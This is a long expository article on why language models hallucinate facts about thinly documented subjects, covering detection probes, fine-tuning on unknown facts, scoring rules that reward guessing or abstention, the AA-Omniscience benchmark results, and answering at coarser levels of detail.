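Different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same kind of error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore fed each answer to a second model and probed the activations of both models. With training on the same dataset, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

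Much of the gain from consulting a second model may come from that model having the answer. In a test on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe on that model's own activations scored 0.825, a probe on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874, and the two together scored 0.879. When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did the checking, the best combination gave the small model's own signal no weight. A second model can help with science questions, but it may be just as unable to give the village's founding year.

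### Certain and wrong about a known fact

A model can be confidently wrong even when its weights contain the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) classify hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether it is certain of its wrong answer.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
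| Lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The researchers tested whether a model knew an answer by asking it each question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt. They counted the answer as known if all six attempts were right and as unknown if none was. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B was right every time on 66 per cent of the questions, never right on 31 per cent and sometimes right on the remaining 3 per cent, which the researchers excluded.

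They then changed the prompt and looked for new errors on the known questions. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when the prompt included an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate and a single worked example. The models now answered between 4 and 14 per cent of the known questions incorrectly, depending on the model, dataset and prompt.

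The researchers checked their division between known and unknown questions by steering the models' activations towards those of right answers. This corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors on known questions but only 5 to 7 per cent of those on unknown ones. Steering adds no facts, so it should work better when the model already stores the answer.

They measured certainty by the probability of the first token, by its lead over the second most likely token and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9 and 43 per cent of the errors on known questions still counted as certain. Confident errors make up a smaller share of all known questions. For example, if a model gets 10 per cent of its known questions wrong after a change of prompt, and is certain in 20 per cent of those cases, it makes confident errors on 2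 per cent of its known questions.

Post-training seems to make a model look more certain when it gets a known question wrong. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested models with prompts written in a child's voice and with misspelled prompts about a student who needs only half marks. In one test of Mistral 7B on known questions, about 20 per cent of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the chat version, about 20 per cent of errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A probability cut-off that catches the base model's errors could therefore miss many of the chat model's.

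Errors made with high certainty also recurred across prompts more often than a random selection of errors would, so they are not just noise. Methods that abstain when certainty is low did well on hallucinations in general but much worse on these high-certainty errors, while the performance of probes dropped less.

Both papers concentrate on facts that the models could recall. They show that high certainty does not rule out an error even when the right answer is stored, but they do not measure how often models make uninformed guesses. The answer 1768 would be such a guess if the model had never learned the village's founding year. Discarding the questions that a model sometimes got right also removed the clearest cases of partial knowledge.

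### Whether a model can tell where its knowledge ends

A model needs to detect where its information about the village runs out if it is to give the river and the district but abstain on the founding year. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, tested this ability. They generated diaries for between 1,000 and 64,000 invented people, with one to eight numbered entries per person. Each entry listed one to eight details, such as the time of day. They trained models on the individual entries and, for some of the people, on examples of recalling all of a person's entries in order when asked. They then made the same request about the other people, whose entries the models had seen only separately. An answer counted as right only if it contained every entry, without errors or additions.

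Every entry was a separate document, and none included the number of entries a person had written. To stop after Tom's fourth entry, a model had to detect that it had no fifth entry to recall. A model that recalled the entries perfectly but stopped at random would be right about one time in eight.

An OPT model with 125 million parameters, trained on 32,000 diarists, was right 92 per cent of the time. Small OPT and Pythia models recalled a seemingly random number of entries, leaving some out or inventing more, while larger ones learned to stop at the right place. Flan-T5, which has a different architecture, improved only when both the model size and the number of diarists increased. Diarists with eight entries were no harder than diarists with one.

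When the researchers put all of a person's entries into a single document instead of scattering them across several, every model recalled them better, and all the Flan-T5 models were nearly perfect. But this version is a weaker test of whether a model can detect the limits of its knowledge, because the end of the document shows where to stop. The difference in recall is relevant to real subjects, whose details usually come from several sources, as the village's do.

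The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn to detect the end of what it has stored about a subject, but weaker evidence that chatbots do so. Prato and colleagues trained their models on the diaries repeatedly until the models had memorised them, and gave them thousands of examples of where to stop. A chatbot's training data may have mentioned the village only once, and the chatbot may have stored the year weakly rather than not at all. The researchers also did not check whether their models could still perform other tasks. They suggest repeating the test with much larger models that are trained on the documents during pretraining.

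### Errors that other wording corrects

Some wrong answers disappear when the question is reworded. Kim and colleagues use this to separate two kinds of confident error. They ask the same question in up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, varying the instructions and the amount of randomness. If any version produces the right answer, they class the error as a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

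If no version produces the right answer and the model never expresses uncertainty, the error is a confabulation. If the model is never right but expresses uncertainty at least once, Kim and colleagues label the question "expressed uncertainty" and do not count it as a hallucination.

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" differently from Farquhar and colleagues. If a model gives ten different wrong years for the village, and no rewording of the question leads it to answer 1742 or express doubt, the error is a confabulation in both senses. If the model answers 1698 every time, the error is a confabulation only in Kim and colleagues' sense.

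Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B were tested on trivia and other short factual questions, first with instructions only to answer, then with an added instruction to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. The table breaks down the questions they answered wrongly.

| Label | Answer-only instructions | With "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

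When an instruction allowed it, the models expressed uncertainty on most of the questions where no rewording could correct their errors. They therefore had some usable sign that they didn't know the answer, but the answer-only instructions had kept them from expressing it. The label requires only one uncertain response among many, so the table does not show how reliably a single request would produce one.

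The share of semantic illusions may be too high, because a lucky guess also counts as recovered knowledge. For the typical semantic illusion, only 17 per cent of paraphrases produced the right answer in Gemma and 13 per cent in Llama. Suppose a model gives the right answer, 1742, a probability of 3 per cent, slightly less than it gives 1768. In 30 random samples, it has a 60 per cent chance of producing 1742 at least once (1 − 0.97³⁰). Kim and colleagues recommend little or no randomness, which reduces this problem, but rewording the question can still change the model's guess.

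They also tested seven uncertainty-based detectors. When the models were instructed only to answer, the detectors missed an average of 34 per cent of confabulations, 36 per cent of semantic illusions and 23 per cent of the cases of expressed uncertainty. When the models could reply "I don't know", they confabulated less often, but the detectors missed 50 per cent of the few confabulations that remained. These averages are rough because the detectors differed widely. Detectors that used the models' activations did best on confabulations, and those that relied on the wording of the answer did worst.

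Kim and colleagues conclude that current detectors respond more to expressed uncertainty than to hallucination. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a label applies to the question as a whole, while a detector is given only the original prompt. A model may have confidently answered "1768" to that prompt and written "I don't know" only in response to another version. A reader would want the detector to flag 1768, but the study counts that as flagging something other than a hallucination.

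Correcting the errors was much harder than detecting them. The seven methods corrected about 30 per cent of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 2 to 4 per cent of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20 per cent of confabulations.

### Which guesses can be detected today

A guess that changes from sample to sample is the easiest to detect. If a model is asked for the village's founding year in separate chats and answers 1768, 1731 and 1790, it almost certainly has no firm memory of the date. Explicitly allowing the model to reply "I don't know" will expose some other guesses. Rewording the question can reveal that a model answers inconsistently about a fact it has stored, although a reader who sees two different years still cannot tell which is right.

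A common default, such as "politician" for an obscure person's occupation, is harder to detect because the model may repeat it every time. Probes have a fair chance of catching it, since unassociated errors produce different activations from right answers. But users of commercial chatbots cannot read those activations, and their access to token probabilities may also be limited. When Pawar and colleagues requested the five most probable tokens at each position, GPT-5.4's interface returned only one.

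No signal reliably detects a wrong answer that the model firmly associates with the entity. If the model always gives the market town's date when asked about the village, its answers agree as much as they would if the date were correct. Disagreement between samples is therefore much stronger evidence of guessing than agreement is of a correct year.

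## How fine-tuning and scoring teach guessing or abstention

A sign of uncertainty inside a model prevents a wrong answer only if training has taught the model to abstain when that sign appears. Developers fine-tune a model on questions with sample answers and compare versions of it by test score. Both practices can teach the model to guess a founding year for the real village when it has none stored, but developers can change both so that it learns to abstain.

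### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

The people or models who write the sample answers may include facts that the base model has not learned. Researchers had long suspected that such examples teach a model to assert things it has no basis for. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2, which is now several generations old.

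Researchers first measured how well the base model knew the answers to questions based on Wikidata facts, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They then sorted the questions into four grades by how well the model knew the answer.

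| Grade | Most probable answer | Random samples | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
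| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions. They tested it on other facts, so it had to answer from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the rest. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on separate questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. Leaving the Unknown examples out made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen. A simple formula described the pattern well:

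accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and Unknown examples that the model has learned, as shares of the training set. If half the set is Unknown, learning all of that half should cost about 4.2 percentage points. The measured accuracy for such a set fell from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent.

The model also got worse at recalling facts it had known well. After 50 passes through a set of Unknown questions alone, it answered 56 per cent of HighlyKnown test questions correctly, compared with 98 per cent after the same training on HighlyKnown questions.

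Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown questions gave the best results. The model then answered 70 per cent of MaybeKnown test questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent after training on HighlyKnown questions, and its accuracy on other questions barely fell. Fine-tuning can therefore make it easier for a model to retrieve what it already partly knows.

### Forgetting or a habit of guessing?

Gekhman and colleagues also tested the model on kinds of questions that were not in the fine-tuning data. For example, learning the locations of unknown places could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. They interpret this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without knowledge.

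A later study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), points to another cause: learning new facts makes a model worse at recalling facts it already knew. The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts rose to 93 per cent as the model learned the question format, then dropped by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts. When the researchers left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent.

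To separate the two explanations, they taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had names blended from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Both kinds were new to the model, so a habit of guessing alone should have done equal damage in both cases. With a million facts, training on the name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on the codes lowered it by at most 4.

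The researchers also made names that were partly code, and measured how closely the base model's activations for each type of name resembled its activations for real cities. As the resemblance increased over four levels, the drop caused by 10,000 new facts grew from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the network as a memory that links a pattern of activity for each subject, k, to an answer. Training that links Bergadena to Greece also changes how strongly Milan points to Greece, by approximately

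η × A × (k_Bergadena · k_Milan),

where η is the learning rate, A depends on the answers involved, and the last term measures the overlap between the two patterns. A code has little overlap with Milan, so learning its country leaves Milan almost untouched. After enough similar names, the model may place Milan in Greece.

Self-distillation, which penalises the model for departing from the output probabilities of a copy saved early in fine-tuning, reduced the damage. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, but lost only about 2 points on the old ones. Developers who don't want to teach new facts can train the attention layers alone. A model trained this way learned the question format but only 1 per cent of the new facts, and kept 93 per cent accuracy on the old ones. On a more ordinary set of 15,000 instructions and responses, accuracy fell from its peak by 7.4 points with standard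 fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

This is good evidence that interference, rather than a habit of guessing, causes most of the errors on facts a model knew before. It is much weaker evidence about facts the model never knew. The base model reliably produced the answer to every question in the final test, so answering was always the right response. The test included no questions about thinly documented subjects, where a habit of guessing would cause errors.

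### What a model learns to do when it has no answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied those questions directly using Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. They argue that when the weights already link a question to its answer, fine-tuning only has to strengthen the link. When the weights lack that link, the example is unfamiliar, and the easiest way to reduce the loss is to learn what the answers to unfamiliar questions look like as a group. The best "blind guess" is the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar examples. Zucchet and colleagues' small models did something similar when they learned which birthplaces were common before they learned each person's birthplace.

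To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions. The right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On new questions, the model moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

They then tried three versions of a trivia set:

- With the real answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
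- With "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions, it abstained more and more instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers on randomly chosen questions, it abstained about equally often whether or not a question was familiar.

Examples of abstention teach a model when to abstain only if they use questions that this particular model cannot answer. If the fine-tuning data give a founding year for every obscure village, the model learns to produce a typical founding year for villages it has no date for.

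### Labelling questions as known or unknown

R-Tuning, a method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, automatically creates examples for training a model to say whether it is sure. The model first answers every question in the training set. If its answer matches the correct one, the question counts as known, and the example ends with a statement that the model is sure. If not, the example ends with a statement that it is unsure. Since the labels come from the model's own answers, another model would get different labels.

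Gekhman and colleagues tried a simpler form of this idea. In a training set with equal numbers of known and Unknown questions, they replaced the answers to the Unknown ones with "I don't know". The table shows the results at the best stopping point, calculated from the published accuracy and response rates.

| Fine-tuning data | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers to all questions | 43% | 57% | 0% |
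| "I don't know" for Unknown questions | 36% | 22% | 41% |

The new labels removed about 35 wrong answers per 100 questions, along with about 7 right ones. They also prevented most of the harm from longer training. After 50 passes, the model was still right on 61.8 per cent of the questions it answered, though it answered slightly fewer.

Labelling facts as either known or unknown works less well when the model knows them only partially. If a developer tests the model only once per question, a MaybeKnown fact can get either label, depending on the worked examples in the prompt. A WeaklyKnown fact always counts as unknown if the developer checks only the model's most probable answer, even though randomly sampled answers are sometimes right. These two grades made up 40 per cent of the questions in the PaLM 2 study. Labelling MaybeKnown facts as unknown would also waste the examples that helped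 that model most.

The label causes a different problem when one answer covers several attributes. Suppose a training question asks for a short description of the real village, and the model gets the district and river right but wrongly dates the founding to 1768. Labeling the whole answer unknown teaches the model to withhold the district and river, while labeling it known encourages the model to add a founding year whenever it describes a village. Asking about each attribute separately would avoid this, but people often ask chatbots for descriptions.

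Training a model to abstain may not generalise, even with accurate labels. Cheang and colleagues found that Llama learned to abstain on 82 per cent of unassociated errors but only 33 per cent of associated ones.

### When a guess earns more than "I don't know"

Developers also shape a model through the tests they use to judge it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. Nine mark each result as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric that may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details.

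Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. A model that gives 1768 a probability of 4 per cent should still answer 1768 to maximise its expected score. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will score higher than the one that abstains when uncertain. Greater accuracy can't remove this incentive altogether because some questions, as Kalai and colleagues point out, are unanswerable for a model of any size.

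Their proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and subtract points for errors. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then

S = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering beats abstaining if S > 0. Multiplying this inequality by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which expands to p − pt > t − pt and simplifies to p > t. The penalty is just large enough to make guessing worthwhile only when p is above the threshold t.

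For an answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right:

| Scoring | Penalty for an error | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy (t = 0) | 0 | 0.3 | Answer |
| t = 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 | Abstain |
| t = 0.75 | 3 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper prints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 matches a threshold of two-thirds.)

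The choice of scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On plain accuracy, the PaLM 2 model that always answered scores 43, and the one trained with "I don't know" labels scores 36. At t = 0.5, the model that always answered scores −14, and the abstaining model scores +14. The abstaining model scores higher if the penalty for an error is more than about a fifth of the credit for a right answer.

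India's JEE entrance exam, earlier versions of the American SAT and several hallucination tests have already used penalties for errors. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the threshold in the instructions for each question and applying the rule to established benchmarks. They argue that a separate hallucination test has little influence if all the prominent leaderboards still reward guessing. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps this argument and uses the term "open rubric" evaluations for tests with stated penalties.

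An open rubric also lets testers check whether a model adjusts to the stakes. They can ask the same questions at t = 0.5 and t = 0.9 and see whether the model abstains more often at the higher threshold, which a model with a fixed tendency to abstain would not do. They can also check whether more than 90 per cent of the answers the model still gives at t = 0.9 are right.

But the rule works only if the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model assigns a 95 per cent probability to 1698 as the village's founding date, when 1698 is actually the date for the nearby market town. The model will answer even at the 0.9 threshold and receive a large penalty, because its confidence gave it no reason to abstain.

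### Rewards during training

The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Kang and colleagues compared two reward schemes that differed only in how they treated abstention. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so answering earned an average of

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3.

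In the first scheme, abstaining earned −3, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing was worthwhile whenever the model had any chance of being right. In the second, abstaining earned 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the probability of being right was above 0.6. On unfamiliar questions, the model trained with the first scheme increasingly guessed, while the model trained with the second increasingly abstained.

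Such a scheme is harder to apply to biographies and other long answers, because developers seldom have an answer key for every detail. They often use a reward model instead, a network trained to predict how good an answer is. But a reward model can lack knowledge too. If it has learned nothing about the village, it has no basis for scoring 1768 below 1742.

Kang and colleagues found that reward models also guess blindly about unfamiliar answers. A reward model scored new unfamiliar answers as true if all the unfamiliar answers in its training data were true, and as false if they were all false. Scoring them as true is the more harmful error, because it rewards the language model for adding details that nobody can check. The researchers therefore trained "conservative" reward models that avoid giving high scores to unfamiliar material. Language models trained with these wrote more factual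 biographies and plot summaries than those trained with standard reward models.

Developers can also reward honest confidence instead of abstention. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues had a model write a confidence q next to its answer, and used the reward

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right, a stated confidence of 90 per cent earns −0.27 on average and a stated confidence of 30 per cent earns 0.09. No other figure earns more than 30 per cent does, because the average reward is always highest when q equals p. Damani and colleagues reported better calibration with no loss of accuracy.

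This reward does not teach a model to abstain. The highest average reward a model can earn is p², which is above zero for any guess with a chance of being right, so the model still names a year. The reader gets the year with a low confidence figure and has to decide what to do with it.

Many developers train models to reason by rewarding them only for right answers, since a program can easily check answers in mathematics and programming. AbstentionBench, the broad test of unanswerable questions that Jung and Gonen cite, found that reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. One likely reason is that these rewards encourage guessing. Another is that almost every problem in this training has an answer, so models get little practice with questions that don't.

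### AA-Omniscience and the current leaders

One widely followed benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), already penalises errors. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares commercial AI models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that were hard for leading models. Models are tested without web search and told to answer only if confident, on the grounds that abstaining is better than being wrong.

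A grading model sorts the responses into right (c), partly right (m), wrong (w) and abstained (a). If the reference answer is 24.8, for example, then 25 counts as partly right and 28.0 as wrong. Three measures follow:

- accuracy = c / (c + m + w + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − w) / (c + m + w + a)
- hallucination rate = w / (m + w + a).

The net score is the threshold rule with t = 0.5, since a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other 10 wrong, its hallucination rate is 100 per cent, even though only 10 per cent of its answers are wrong.

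The table gives some results from November 2025. The net scores for the last three models are calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score of the 36 models, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered more questions correctly. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), attributes Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. Only three models scored above zero, the score for answering "I don't know" to all 6,000 questions.

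Hallucination rates still differed widely between models in the spring of 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists rates for 26 models, from 22 per cent for a version of Grok 4.20 to 94 per cent for gpt-oss-20B, with fifteen above 80 per cent. Stanford HAI adds that a lower rate implies either more knowledge or a better sense of uncertainty. Only the second follows from the definition, because the formula doesn't include correct answers.

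In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed the questions that had become too easy. On 1 November, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent.

The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 68 − 46 = 22 per cent of the questions. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, which for Fable 5.1 is 22/32, or about 69 per cent. Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 65 to 73 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11 per cent. If its accuracy is x per cent, then x − 0.11(100 − x) = 54, so x is about 59.

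| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Otherwise, Carbon is. At t = 0.75, Carbon would score about 45 points and Fable 5.1 about 2 on the same responses. But the models answered under one general instruction, and Fable 5.1 might have abstained more often if the prompt had stated a heavier penalty.

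The top score rose from 4.8 to 54 in a year, but the two versions contain different questions, so the rise does not measure how much models improved. Easier questions are unlikely to explain it, because most models scored lower on the new version than on the old one.

Developers could also train on the questions that Artificial Analysis has made public. The company compared scores on the public and private questions for 86 models and found a correlation of 0.991, with an average difference of only 0.2 points. If many developers had trained on the public questions, their models should have scored noticeably higher on them.

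### Abstaining on facts the model knows

Lowering a model's hallucination rate can also reduce the number of useful answers it gives. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in November 2026, at 4 per cent, but it was not in the top three for net score. Its net score was therefore no higher than about 46, and by the calculation used for Carbon, it answered at most about half of the questions correctly. It may know less than Carbon, or it may abstain on questions that it could answer. The three measures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

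To find out, a tester could ask every question twice, once with permission to abstain and once with an instruction to give a best guess. The over-abstention rate would be

(right when made to guess, but abstained when allowed to) / (right when made to guess).

Some forced answers would be right by luck, which would make the rate slightly too high for questions with few possible answers but would have little effect for founding years.

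The training experiments suggest that the loss of correct answers can be large. PaLM 2 lost about a sixth of its right answers after training with "I don't know" labels, and the Llama model that Cheang and colleagues tuned on unassociated errors abstained on nearly 30 per cent of the prompts it had previously answered correctly.

A model can be expected to over-abstain when the penalty for wrong answers is high and its confidence is uninformative. Suppose a model could answer 40 of 100 questions correctly but is equally confident on all 100. Under Kang and colleagues' second reward scheme, each answer earns an average of 5 × 0.4 − 3 = −1. Training would therefore push the model to abstain on all 100 and lose the 40 correct answers.

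Now suppose that the model's confidence separates the questions into two groups of 50, and that it would answer 35 correctly in the first group and 5 in the second. In the first group p is 0.7, so answering earns an average of 0.5 per question. In the second group p is 0.1, so abstaining is better. The model keeps 35 of its 40 right answers and makes 15 errors instead of the 60 it would make by answering every question. The same penalty would make the model useless if its confidence did not separate the questions.

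For thinly documented facts, wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions both harm readers. A reader has little chance of discovering that a model gave the wrong founding year for the village. If the model has stored the right year but says "I don't know", the reader may not find it anywhere else, since only one page of local history gives it. Someone curious about the village might want an answer that is 60 per cent likely to be right, while someone writing its guidebook might want 95 per cent. Kalai and colleagues accept that no single penalty can match the harm an error does to every user, which is one reason they want the prompt to state the confidence threshold.

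## Answering only as far as the knowledge goes

A confidence threshold suits a question with one answer, such as the year a village was founded. But people often ask for a description, and a model may have learned only some details of a thinly documented subject. If it can only answer in full or abstain, it has to either fill the gaps with guesses or withhold what it knows.

Even for single facts, a model that abstains when its confidence is low withholds many right answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25 per cent of its answers wrong and whose confidence had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5 per cent by abstaining, the model had to discard 52 per cent of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published tests of factual questions,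 the loss was still about 28 per cent, and it fell below 5 per cent only at 0.95 or more. Some probes have reached that level on errors that vary between samples, but they do worse on errors that a model repeats.

A model can also give its confidence for each claim, or answer more coarsely, such as "the early nineteenth century" instead of "1823". It can state where its knowledge stops, as in "I know the field but not the title", or search for the missing information.

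### Five claims about a composer

Suppose someone asks a model who Ambrose Tallowick was. The name is invented, but in this example he is a real composer about whom very little has been written. The model has five claims about him and assigns each a probability of being true. It also has a less specific version of each of the three least likely claims.

| Claim | Probability | Coarser version | Probability |
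|---|---|---|---|
| He composed English church music | 0.96 | – | – |
| He was a parish organist in Lincolnshire | 0.82 | – | – |
| He was born in 1823 | 0.30 | Born in the early nineteenth century | 0.85 |
| He wrote an oratorio called *The Walls of Jericho* | 0.20 | Wrote an oratorio | 0.78 |
| He studied in Leipzig | 0.35 | Studied in Germany | 0.45 |

The threshold is 0.75, which under the scoring rule described earlier suits a reader for whom an error costs three times what a right answer is worth. A fully confident answer ignores it:

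> Ambrose Tallowick, born in 1823, composed English church music. He studied in Leipzig and became a parish organist in Lincolnshire. He wrote the oratorio *The Walls of Jericho*.

If the probabilities are calibrated, an answer like this contains on average 2.63 true claims (0.96 + 0.82 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.35) and 2.37 false ones. A reader can't tell from the wording which claims are true, and might search library catalogues for an oratorio that never existed.

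The blanket disclaimer keeps the same text and adds a sentence:

> Some of these details may be wrong, so please check anything important.

The warning is true, but it applies equally to the claim about church music, which is almost certainly right, and to the title, which is probably wrong. A reader who takes it seriously has to check all five claims.

A model that abstained unless the whole answer passed the threshold would give the reader nothing. If the claims were independent, the chance that all five are true would be less than 2 per cent.

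The claim-by-claim answer uses the most specific version of each claim that passes the threshold:

> Ambrose Tallowick composed English church music and was probably a parish organist in Lincolnshire. He was probably born in the early nineteenth century, but I don't know the year. I think he wrote an oratorio, but I don't know its title. I don't know where he studied.

The answer makes four claims, of which on average 3.41 are true and 0.59 false. Because it leaves out the date, the reader learns less if 1823 happens to be right, but knows which facts are still missing. Someone about to search the parish registers might want the guess as well, as long as the model labels it: "possibly 1823, though that is little more than a guess".

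How a model words an admission of ignorance also matters. "I don't know the title" describes the model's knowledge, but "the title is not known" is a claim about the historical record, and the model may have no evidence for it. An answer that admits ignorance on one point can still be false on others. In PhantomBench, some abstentions contained invented facts about related subjects.

### Coarser answers

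A model's guesses can agree on part of an answer. When Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when the academic Mark Bils was born, it answered 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. He was born on 1 December 1958, so every answer had the right year but the wrong day and month. A test that accepts only the full date would give the model no credit for knowing the year.

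They therefore built a set of 12,452 questions with answers at several levels of detail. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the accepted answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. A response counts as accurate if it matches any level, and its informativeness is

exp(−λ(i − 1)),

where i is 1 for the most specific answer, 2 for the next and so on, and λ sets how quickly the credit falls. A language model wrote the coarser answers from Wikidata descriptions. In a check of 124 questions, all its answers were correct, though a few were too obvious to be worth anything, such as "a music label" for a question about which music label represents a singer.

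The researchers also tried producing coarser answers. The model answers each question several times, and the researchers then use a second prompt to extract what the answers have in common. For Bils, the result should be "1958". If the answers share nothing useful, the output is "I don't know".

The results come from PaLM 2, a 2023 model, so they are dated. When the medium-sized version answered normally, 50 per cent of its answers were wrong and about 5 per cent were right but coarse. The combined answers and an instruction to abstain when unsure each reduced errors to between 35 and 37 per cent. With the instruction, the model abstained on about 20 per cent of questions. With the combined answers, it abstained on 7 per cent and gave right but coarse answers to 20 per cent. By subtraction, the combined answers also reduced fully specific right answers from about 45 to about 37 per cent,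 so some of the coarse answers replaced exact ones that were right.

Coarser answers helped most with rare subjects. Accuracy on the most specific answers dropped steeply as Wikipedia page views fell, but accuracy at any level of detail stopped falling once the larger PaLM 2 combined its answers. Yona and colleagues conclude that the model had coarse knowledge of even very rare entities, but they acknowledge that coarse answers are also easier to guess, which is a problem for this conclusion. A model could answer "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name. Similarly, "the early nineteenth century" could come from what the model has learned about Tallowick, or only from what it has learned about composers of oratorios.

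Long answers need more steps. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had a model write an answer, split it into single claims and state its confidence in each. For every claim below a threshold, the model wrote a series of less specific versions and scored those. As in the composer example, the procedure kept the most specific version above the threshold, or dropped the claim if none passed. The model then combined the results into a new text.

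To measure how much a claim tells the reader, they counted how far it narrows the possibilities:

I(c) = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of entities of that type).

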